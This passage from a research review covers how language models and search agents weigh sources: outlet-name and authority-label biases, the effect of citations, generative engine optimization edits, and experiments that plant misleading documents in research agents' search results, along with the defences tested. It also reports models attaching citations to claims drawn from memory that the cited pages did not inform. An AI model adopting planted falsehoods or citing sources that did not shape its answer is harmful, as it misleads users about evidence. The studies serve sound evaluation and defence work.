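In the indirect tests by Khan and colleagues, larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in health and medicine, but 19% of the time in computer vision. Varying by subject is more useful than a fixed ranking by prestige, because a medical journal's editors have no special expertise in computer vision.

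Models' preferences also depended on how a source was described. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X, "@apfactcheck". Models also responded differently when a source was described as "established in" a given year than when its equivalent age was given in years. Follower counts had inconsistent effects, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that all their models favoured higher counts. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. The credential with the most consistent effect was the h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a venue's recent papers.

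Khan and colleagues tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents coverage from the American left, centre and right. For each event, the model had to choose one of three articles. Models tended to avoid the right-leaning articles even when the outlets were hidden, and showing the outlets strengthened this tendency. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, many models chose right-leaning articles labelled with left-leaning or centrist names. Telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the bias.

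Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, examined citations instead. They collected 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article that could answer it. Five models wrote answers with citations, and the experimenters calculated

CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

where CPI is the citation preference index and L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. All five models had positive scores, from 4.97 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.15. The highest score is equivalent to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones, a modest but consistent difference.

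Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the scores, though a slight left-leaning preference remained. Swapping the names almost reversed the original bias. The models also identified an outlet's politics much better from its name than from the article. GPT-4o was right 99.8% of the time with only the name and 63.6% with only the text, where guessing would give 50%. Search methods such as BM25 scored close to zero and reacted much less to the names, so this bias arises mainly when the model writes its answer.

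The swaps show that outlet names affect citations, but a name may suggest a reputation for careful reporting as well as a political position. If models associate left-leaning outlets with higher journalistic standards, a preference for apparent quality would produce the same scores as a political preference. Separating the two would require comparing outlets with similar reliability ratings but different politics.

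Two other studies found effects of outlet names. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) selected ten outlets and found that, among these, ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited left-leaning ones such as the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* and rarely cited Fox News. The pattern was less clear for Gemini because 99.4% of its citations were to sources outside the ten. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outlet names influence models even when the task is to summarize news or classify its political leaning.

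### Source preferences in newer search agents

The most recent large test, *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. The models acted as agents, searching the live web and selecting items that met the user's requirements, so the results concern what models choose rather than whether they believe a fact. But they show that models from 2026 still respond to source names.

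Song and colleagues compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia.

They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one. The worse item won 68% of the time, at the median, when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2% of the time when the sites were swapped. Part of this difference could come from qualities the requirements left out, such as a clearer description.

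To isolate the effect of the source, Song and colleagues swapped the source information between paired items that met the same requirements, keeping each item's title and description. The same item did better with a favoured source in all 36 combinations of model and subject. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the advantage was 27.0 percentage points for products and 14.1 for academic papers. In another experiment, hiding the sources weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so other differences between the items may matter too. Restoring only the web address, which search results usually include, brought back most of the lost effect.

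Training can create such preferences without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. When one shop had supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70.1% to 75.1% of the time, even though the products were equally good. When the share was 20%, they chose it 24.5% to 28.5% of the time. With an even split, they had almost no preference.

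Agents were especially likely to rely on the source when information was missing. If a product's description omitted the price, some reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference for that shop in all five models tested. Models could develop similar preferences among factual sources. If government records are usually right in the training data, a model could learn to favour anything that resembles one. This would often help, but it could also lead the model to ignore better evidence in the text.

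The reason language models favour particular news outlets is less clear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlet names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts, which cannot distinguish praise from criticism, did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high.

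### Users and authors as sources

The user can be a source too. Someone might write, "I know the Tarnholt bridge opened in 1921, but who built it?" when the retrieved page gives 1911. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested six models on conflicts between a user's statement and text from a database. The models tended to follow the user even when the user was wrong. Li and colleagues call this "authority bias", although a user may have no authority on the subject. Developers train chat models to follow users' instructions, which could also make the models too ready to accept users' factual claims.

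Labelling a source as a user has less consistent effects. Schuster and colleagues attributed one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's answer and larger ones the user's, except that Gemma models of every size chose the user's. Both tables were part of the context, and neither was a statement by the actual user.

Labels can also identify a document as written by a person or by a language model. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions, each with a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers labelled that document "Human" and the others "LLM", or the reverse, and measured how well each model cited the right one.

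Citations were better when the useful document had the "Human" label. Precision, the share of citations that were correct, was 5.4 to 15.6 percentage points higher than with the labels reversed. Recall, the share of useful documents that the model cited, was 7.2 to 18.2 points higher. The bias persisted when people had written all the documents and when a model had rewritten all of them, so the label itself had an effect.

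A label can change which page a model cites without much effect on its answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 77.6% when useful human-written documents were labeled correctly and 75.8% when the labels were reversed.

These findings are compatible with some retrievers' preference for model-written text, because the retrievers in those tests responded to wording, whereas Abolghasemi and colleagues tested an explicit label, which many web pages lack. The preference for human labels also extends beyond factual questions. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged literary passages. Without labels, the models chose the AI-written passage 49.4% of the time. Labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points towards the passage labelled as human-written, compared with 13.7 points for people.

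### Which ranking would be right

Although the experiments above don't establish how models should treat sources, ignoring sources altogether would be a poor solution. Dai and colleagues found that hiding outlet names reduces political bias, but they advise against it because the names help separate established journalism from unverified websites. A model without outlet names would be easier to mislead with planted text.

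Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good. A civil registry has direct access to birth records, and a newspaper has editors and a reputation to lose, while anyone can create a social media account in a few minutes. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), which covers political questions in the United States and Japan, similarly argues for citing more primary sources when a question has a definite answer. For a question about what a law says, the primary source would be the law itself.

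But the same study notes that primary sources may present only the favourable side of a subject, and recommends secondary sources where the public has reason to doubt the primary ones. For example, a town council may be the best source for when its bridge opened but a poor one for whether it wasted money building it. A fixed ranking of source types would put the council first on both questions.

Schuster and colleagues also object to their own position that institutions can come under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, and that they often reproduce social inequalities. A resident whose complaints the council ignored may know more about the bridge's safety than the official report contains. A model that always ranks individuals last would tend to ignore the resident too.

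Expertise creates another exception. Few people would rank *Pravda* above Oppenheimer on nuclear physics, even though *Pravda* was a newspaper and Oppenheimer an individual. Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences for academic journals depended on the subject, which suggests that models can take some account of expertise. The test with invented people could not show much of this, because an academic title without a field doesn't indicate what its holder knows.

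A ranking of sources that works in one country may fail in another. Schuster and colleagues used English prompts and American naming patterns, and Dai and colleagues used political labels that mainly reflect American views. Where a government controls the press, an official statement and a newspaper report may have the same origin, and the only independent account may come from individuals on social media. Developers could adjust the ranking by country, but they would then have to decide which governments to trust.

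Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust source preferences. This would avoid imposing one developer's judgment on everyone, and a historian could tell the system to favour archives. It would also let someone exclude every outlet that disagrees with them. A compromise would be to let users change the ranking but still require the system to report serious disagreement among the sources.

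## References and signs of authority inside a document

Besides an outlet's name, a model may find signs of credibility in the text of a page, such as references, expert quotations, statistics or the format of a scientific paper. The Tarnholt blog, for example, cites a book for the date 1921, so that date appears to have a published source to anyone who sees only the four pages.

### What a reference can establish

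A reference is good evidence for a claim only if the cited work exists, supports the claim and is sound. Until someone checks these things, the reference is only an apparent citation, because its presence on the page establishes none of them.

A reader can see that the blog names a book, but needs a library catalogue to check whether the book exists and a copy of it to check whether it supports the date. The book might describe a railway bridge two miles upstream, or give 1921 as the year the council widened the road. Even if it gives 1921 as the opening date, the reader still has to ask how its author knew. An engineer with access to the construction records is a better source than someone who copied a tourist leaflet.

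These failures have different implications. If the book doesn't exist, someone invented it, and the rest of the blog deserves less trust. If it is about another bridge, the blogger made a mistake. If it gives the wrong date for the right bridge, the blogger cited it correctly and the error is in the book. In each case, the bad reference removes a reason to believe the date but doesn't prove it wrong.

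A model that answers in a single pass can detect that a document cites a book, and might recognize the book from its training. A search agent can also look the book up, though an out-of-print local history may have no text online. The accuracy of citations that models write themselves is a separate problem.

### Circular citation

In circular citation, a claim's references lead back to the claim itself. One documented case began in 2008, when an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Randall, 2014) describes how websites and newspapers began to use the name, and how Wikipedia's article later cited one of the newspapers as its source.

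That reference would pass most checks because the newspaper article existed and used the name. Someone would find the problem only by asking where the newspaper got the name. The same could happen in Tarnholt if the book's author took 1921 from the blog and the blogger later added the book as a reference.

Citations can also create false authority without forming a circle. Greenberg (2009), in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, traced through the literature the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce β-amyloid and are injured by it. β-amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He found 242 papers on the subject, with 675 relevant citations between them that formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief.

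The number of citation paths can far exceed the amount of evidence. If ten recent papers each cite the same five reviews, and each review cites the same two experiments, there are 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 paths but only two experiments. Greenberg found that the biomedical authors who built up the belief tended not to cite papers with contrary evidence, which he called citation bias. Papers with no data of their own spread the claim, which he called amplification. Some authors turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it as one, which was one form of what he called invention. He found the same distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

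A search of such a literature might return ten real papers that each cite real references for the same weakly supported claim. To see how weak the support is, a model would have to follow the citations back to the experiments and look for papers that nobody cited. Checking that the references exist would not help, and checking whether each cited paper makes the claim would expose only some of the distortions.

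### Early evidence that references matter little

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether references make a document more persuasive to a model. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web pages on both sides through Google. They took the most relevant passage from each page. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without the pages' web addresses, and told it to answer using only that text.

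Their measure is a passage's win rate. For a passage p in favour of "yes", it is

WR(p, q) = (number of trials in which the model answers "yes") / (number of trials)

where the trials pair p with different passages for "no" on the same question q, in both orders. If a passage meets six opponents, it has 12 trials, and if the model sides with it in nine of them, its win rate is 75%.

Wan and colleagues had another model, Claude Instant, edit the "yes" passages and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the passages. Compared with this control, adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect, as did making the text more confident, objective or technical. Edits that made a passage more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, including one that only added a line at the top saying the text was about the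 question.

Another edit that they classed as a relevance edit added a single sentence that made the passage's answer obvious. That sentence matches the passage to the question, but it also saves the model from inferring the answer. Models may prefer relevant text or directly stated answers, and either preference could explain the result. Later experiments with search agents suggest that the preference for directly stated answers is strong.

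The test of references has limits. Claude Instant had to add references without consulting any sources, so it could only recall or invent them, and it was told to leave the content unchanged. A reference that adds no content may persuade less than one that comes with a finding. The models tested, GPT-4, Claude Instant and three small open-weight models built on Llama 2, are now several generations old.

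### Added references and a page's visibility

Research on generative engine optimization (GEO) appeared to find the opposite. GEO means editing web pages so that AI search products use them more, as search engine optimization does for ordinary search. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and asked for an answer with citations. They then had a language model edit one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the new answers with the old.

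They measured visibility, the share of the answer attributed to a page:

V(c) = Σ |s| · w(s) / Σ |s|

The top sum covers the sentences s that cite page c, and the bottom sum covers every sentence in the answer. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and the weight w(s) falls exponentially as sentences appear later in the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the five pages' shares added to 100%.

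| Edit | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Added citations | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Added keywords | 17.7% |

Adding quotations raised visibility by 41% in relative terms, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that GEO can improve visibility by "up to 40%". Adding citations raised it by 27%. But polishing the wording worked just as well as adding citations, so the gain from citations may have come from having a language model rewrite the page rather than from the references. The experiment had no control like the trivial edit Wan and colleagues used, which would have helped rule this out.

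When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible and the top page became 30.3% less visible. Visibility is measured as a share of 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose.

An apparent citation can contain very little and still raise a page's visibility, as one of their examples shows. A page about Swiss chocolate gave consumption figures. When an edited version attributed the figures to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, that the experiment did not strongly require added references and statistics to be truthful. An edited page could therefore gain visibility even if the source it cited did not exist.

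### Later tests of the same edits

The gains have not held up well. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested edits from the original study, including added citations and statistics, on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of the six subject areas involved answering questions, and the other three recommending products. The study measured how much earlier the model cited a page after the edit. According to Martinez, only three of the 54 combinations of edit and subject area showed a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. Moving a page higher in the context had a much larger effect than any of the edits.

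*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) repeated several of the edits with Google's Gemini. On all three sets of questions, pages with more fluent wording were more visible than pages with added citations, quotations or statistics. On two sets, adding citations was the least effective of the four edits. This strengthens the suspicion that references were not what made the original edits work.

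Martinez's review also covers an experiment with 252,000 trials on six models, in which a page's relevance and position in the context were the main influences on which page a model cited first. This agrees with the early finding about relevance, although that experiment measured answers rather than citations.

An edit that helps a page once it is in the model's context can also make the page less likely to get there, and so do more harm than good overall. The original GEO experiment did not measure this because it put the edited page straight into the context. SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the search stages, found that editing only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely on average to be among the top 20 search results, and 16% less likely to be in the top ten after reranking. The chance of a final citation fell by 6%.

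On the live web, pages with signs of authority may be cited more often for other reasons. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that commonly recommended features, including boxes with information about the author, appear effective in comparisons between websites but were not associated with more citations among pages on the same website. Sites that add author boxes may be better known or better run. The within-site comparison is observational, so it cannot rule out other differences between pages.

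The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different outcomes. A model can quote a page at length to reject it, which would raise the page's visibility but not its win rate. A page can also move from third to first in the list of citations without changing the answer. The age of the models probably does not explain the original disagreement, since both early experiments used models from the same period. Testing the same edit on current models and measuring both visibility and the final answer would be more informative than another test of either alone.

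### Citations attached to single claims

A third kind of experiment attaches a citation to a single claim, without retrieval or competing documents. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) does this with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts. The claims are true or false statements from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and the citations name either real or fabricated publications. Each claim also appears without a citation for comparison. Three small open-weight models answered the full set, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts.

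Khurana and colleagues found that real and fabricated citations both raised what they call the hallucination rate, averaged over true and false claims, in all seven models. The increase was largest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Adding a fabricated citation to true claims raised the rate from 17.6% to 37.3% in GPT 5.4 mini and from 32.1% to 47.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 13.0% to 16.3% in DeepSeek V3.2.

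Whether this is evidence that citations make models more credulous depends on what counts as a hallucination. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, received each response with the correct label for the claim and details of the citation, and marked whether the response was a hallucination. Two people checked a sample of 1,500 responses, and agreement was high. But the published description of the method does not define "hallucination".

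Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as denials of a correct fact. If so, fabricated citations made models less likely to believe the claims they were attached to. The results for false claims fit this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, where fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points. These models apparently became more sceptical of all cited claims, true or false, rather than deferring to the citations. In Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, errors rose on both true and false claims, so greater scepticism cannot be the whole explanation there.

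The models might also have been objecting to the citation and not the claim. A "real" citation in this test exists but need not support the claim, and half of all citations came from a different field than the claim. For general knowledge, the real citations all came from the other three fields. If a true statement about a film star was attributed to a cardiology journal, a model might dispute the attribution, and the judge might mark this as an error. DeepSeek V3.2's results on legal claims give some support to this explanation, since its error rate was 35.7% with citations from other fields and 7.0% with legal citations. But Claude Haiku 4.5 responded almost identically to citations from the same field and from others, so a mismatch of fields does not explain its errors.

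The paper also overstates one result by describing true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition in every model. Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 24.1% in that condition, but 42.2% on false claims without any citation. DeepSeek V3.2 also made more errors on uncited false claims.

Placing the citation before the claim, as in "According to...", was among the two most disruptive formats in five of the seven models, and giving only an author and year was the least disruptive in six. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. This does not necessarily conflict with models' preferences among named sources, because every citation here named some kind of publication rather than a random social media account.

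### A misleading document in a research agent's sources

In the experiments so far, the model made one decision about a small amount of text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested search agents that write long reports. They took 100 research tasks and chose a false conclusion for each, which they checked by hand against authoritative sources. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, generated documents supporting each conclusion. Each document imitated a scientific paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post, and named an institution with high, medium or low apparent authority. There were five institutions at each level, giving up to 60 documents per task, and 5,933 documents in total remained after quality checks.

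Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B or Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it only mentioned or refuted it. A judge model classified the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

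None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without any misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to 59.5% with two, a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Unless they were testing the effect of number, style or institutional authority, the researchers used three documents in the style of a paper from a high-authority institution.

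They also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. Its adoption rate was 27% with one document and 54% with three, then levelled off. They could not insert documents into Gemini's search results, so they supplied them as local files and left its web search on. An agent may treat files that appear to come from the user differently from pages it found itself.

Apparent authority and style both affected adoption:

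| Feature of the documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Scientific paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source agents, the style made more difference than the institution. The style of a paper includes its structure, tone and level of detail, so the result does not isolate the effect of references. Blogs were more persuasive than news articles, which is odd because the models in the experiments on named sources favoured newspapers over individuals. This is possibly because a blog has room to argue for a conclusion, while a news article mainly reports it.

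The documents' rank in the search results hardly affected adoption, which averaged 66.2% when they were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. Position had a strong effect in Puerto and colleagues' test, but that test measured the order of citations. An agent that reads all its results may cite the top one first without giving it more weight.

Timing mattered far more. The average was 40.5% when the agents received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them partway through, and 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. WebThinker did better than DeerFlow when the documents came at the start (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly worse when they came at the end. WebThinker breaks a task into smaller questions and compresses what it finds, which gives it more chances to drop or contradict an early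 false claim. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the research it does after receiving the documents, rather than from a better ability to reject a bad one.

### Detection without rejection

Before using the documents, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search judge each one, and kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of the five models also powered the open-source agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, classed all the retained documents as misleading when asked to verify them, but as part of an agent it adopted the false conclusion in at least 60% of its reports under the standard conditions.

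All five models judged the included documents misleading, so the agents' failures were not due to documents that the underlying models were unable to identify. This does not prove that the models are good at detecting falsehoods, because their agreement was a condition for inclusion. The researchers revised documents that failed the check until all five models agreed or the allowed attempts ran out, and a model that called everything misleading would also have passed. A model searches for evidence against a document when asked about it alone, but may search only for more material when asked to write a report.

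The agents' mistakes are also easier to understand in some tasks than in others. Some false conclusions contradicted authoritative sources, but others concerned a method, event or result that did not exist. Reliable sources rarely deny the existence of something nobody has heard of, so an agent might find no evidence against the claim unless it checked whether the supposed source or study was real, and a human researcher in a hurry might make the same mistake.

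The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. One added instructions to the original request, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, to support important claims with primary or independent sources, and to qualify or omit weakly supported ones. The other had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim and revise it, using the same search results, including the misleading documents.

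| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions before research | 37–57% |
| Checking the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped every model, but by very different amounts. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three by general benchmark scores, combining them gave a rate of 62%, worse than the 57% and 58% with each alone. The checking agent may have found the misleading documents again and taken them as confirmation. A checker that used a separate collection of sources would avoid this problem, unless the same false claim had spread there too.

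### Direct answers and underlying records

The false documents in that experiment contained long arguments for their conclusions. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether a short, direct answer could outweigh records that contradict it. An agent can work out the answer to each of its 100 questions from two separate sets of records, but no single record contains the answer.

For one question, an agent must combine a supplier directory, certificate expiry dates and delivery times to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and made all three of its March deliveries on time. The correct answer is Brindle Components. In the "noisy" version of the test, the researchers kept all the original records available and added a short review in a trade publication that named a different supplier, Orison Fabrication.

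| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

When the false document was added, the four models in the table lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy. They gave the specific false answer to between 72.6% and 98.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, answered only 13.0% of the questions correctly without the false document, so its smaller drop to 5.7% does not show that it is robust.

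Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.4 stopped searching too early. According to its search logs, it made an average of 4.5 searches with the false document present, instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It still found at least one truthful record for every question, so in most cases it had seen some of the evidence but not enough to work out the answer.

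*DRNOISE* separates failing to find a refutation from failing to use one. If r is the probability that an agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops, the probability that it gives the false answer is

d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

where δ₀ is the probability of giving the false answer without having found the evidence, and δ₁ the probability of giving it anyway after finding the evidence. Better reasoning about conflicts can lower δ₁, but it does nothing for an agent that stops too early. In the simplest case, the agent needs m further steps to refute the claim, stops with probability s before each, and always answers correctly if it completes them. If it accepts the false answer whenever it stops early, then

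d = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

In this model, an agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of four steps would give the false answer 59% of the time, even though it uses the evidence perfectly whenever it has all of it. Real agents don't always use the evidence this well. In two of the three failed runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after its search had already returned evidence that refuted it.

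The false answer was less persuasive when it appeared to come from a weak source, but an ordinary source was nearly as persuasive as an impressive one. GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer for 84.0% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when it came from a trade review, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also more tentative, which could account for some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source agents, with a small gap between high and medium authority and a larger one between medium and low.

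GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly in a single baseline run, and 28 when given a general instruction to verify evidence. Two more specific instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised the number to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote these two instructions with the false summaries in mind. The results therefore show that GPT-5.4 can do much better when told what to look for, but they don't show whether the same instructions would work against other kinds of false document.

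The test is harder than many real searches because no single sentence states the correct answer. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated it directly, GPT-5.4 answered 63 questions correctly instead of 12. It still gave the false answer to 29 of the 81 questions it had answered correctly without the false document. When they put all the records for a question into the context, so that the model no longer had to search, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it.

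## What a model's own citations show

A cited page can support a model's sentence, have influenced it, or be reliable, and each of these can be true without the other two. For example, when an AI search product answers "1921" and puts a link after the date, the linked page may support the date without having influenced the answer, though a reader may assume that the date came from that page.

Suppose the Tarnholt bridge were real and the blog had been in the training data. A model might produce 1921 from parametric knowledge and then link to one of the three websites. The website supports the sentence but didn't influence it, and it is only an unreliable copy. Or an anonymous forum post might say that two brothers "worked on" the bridge, and the model might write that they designed it. The post influenced that sentence but doesn't support it, and it isn't a reliable source. A model might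 also write 1921 and cite the town archive. The archive is reliable, but its page gives 1911, so it neither supports the date nor influenced it.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) follows earlier researchers in calling a citation "correct" if the page supports the claim, and "faithful" if the page also influenced it. A reader can check support by opening the page, and can judge the page's reliability by finding out who published it. Readers can't see whether the page influenced the claim, so researchers measure this by changing the documents and asking the model again.

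### Removing a page

The simplest test removes one document and keeps everything else the same. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, measures the influence of a document d as

I(d) = |P(a | q, D without d) − P(a | q, D)|

where P is the probability of an answer a to the question q, and D is the full set of documents. With made-up numbers, the test might give these results for the bridge:

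| Pages removed | Probability of 1921 | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| One of the three websites | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| The archive | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All three websites | 0.06 | 0.74 |

Removing any one website hardly affects the answer, because the other two still give 1921. The most influential single page is the archive, which contradicts the answer. Only removing all three websites shows that the date came from them. Removing one page at a time can therefore underestimate the influence of sources that repeat each other.

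Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a yes-or-no version in *Did the Model Use That?*. They count a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it supports, but gives that answer in at most one of four reruns without that information. They count it as non-influential if at least three of the four reruns still give that answer. By this rule, each Tarnholt website would usually be non-influential.

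The result also depends on what counts as a change. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested a question about whether two filmmakers had the same nationality by removing its ten documents one at a time. The model had cited exactly the two documents that the test set lists as evidence, but one scored as having little influence on the answer, while seven uncited documents scored as influential. The score mostly compares the words of the old and new answers, so rewording counts as influence even if the conclusion stays the same. It averaged 0.97 out of 1 in this example, which suggests that removing almost any document changed the wording.

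### Replacing a fact

The second test changes a fact instead of removing a page. For the bridge, an experimenter would replace 1921 with 1923 on all three websites, including their headings, and ask again. If the model now answers 1923, the date came from the pages. If it still answers 1921, the date came from parametric knowledge. An answer of 1911, or one that gives both 1921 and 1923, would not show where the date came from.

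The headings matter because a model can read the original date in them. Abbas and colleagues at first edited only the body of each passage. In 31% to 95% of the cases they had classed as coming from memory, the true value was still visible in a title or the question. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Changing every page at once shows whether the answer depends on the documents or on parametric knowledge, but not which page mattered. If the experimenter instead changed the date on just one website and the answer remained 1921, either the other two websites or parametric knowledge could be responsible.

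### Cited claims that came from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran the substitution test on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B. In the main test, each model answered 800 factual questions using five retrieved passages and added its own citations. The test included only claims with a number, such as a year, that also appeared in the passages.

The share of these citable claims that came from parametric memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% in Llama, and was 13.3% in the largest Qwen model. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. For example, when the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5 7B still gave the true year, 1977, and cited three of those passages for it.

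The rate depends on how far the false value is from the truth. These figures come from moving most dates by 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% in the 14B model. A date that is decades off is easier to reject, and rejecting it may be good judgment, so Abbas and colleagues describe the rate as resistance to contradicting evidence.

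In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, repeating the false value but also giving the one it had learned and flagging that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise this model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

In ordinary use, a page and the model's parametric knowledge usually agree. The test shows which one the model would follow if they disagreed, but that may not be the one that produced the sentence when they agreed.

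The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Abbas and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more affected, but they did not test any. Researchers only need to control the documents to run the substitution test, so others could run it on commercial models.

### Why checking support is not enough

The standard way to check citations automatically is with an entailment model, a network that estimates whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested four of these on answers from all six language models. They measured how often a checker rated a claim drawn from memory as less supported than one drawn from the passages. Guessing would be right half the time. Across the 24 pairings of checker and language model, the rate averaged 0.532 and ranged from 0.415 to 0.650, no better than chance.

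Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees with its answer. In ordinary use, even a perfect checker would miss this, because the cited source does support the answer even though it didn't influence it.

But this explanation does not fit their experiment. They had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages. A good checker should have noticed this difference. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers missed changed numbers. The argument that a passage's support for a claim cannot reveal whether it influenced the claim is a logical one and does not depend on this result.

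The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on average. Even this was not accurate enough to use. If missing a claim from memory is c times as costly as flagging a sound citation, flagging helps only when

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

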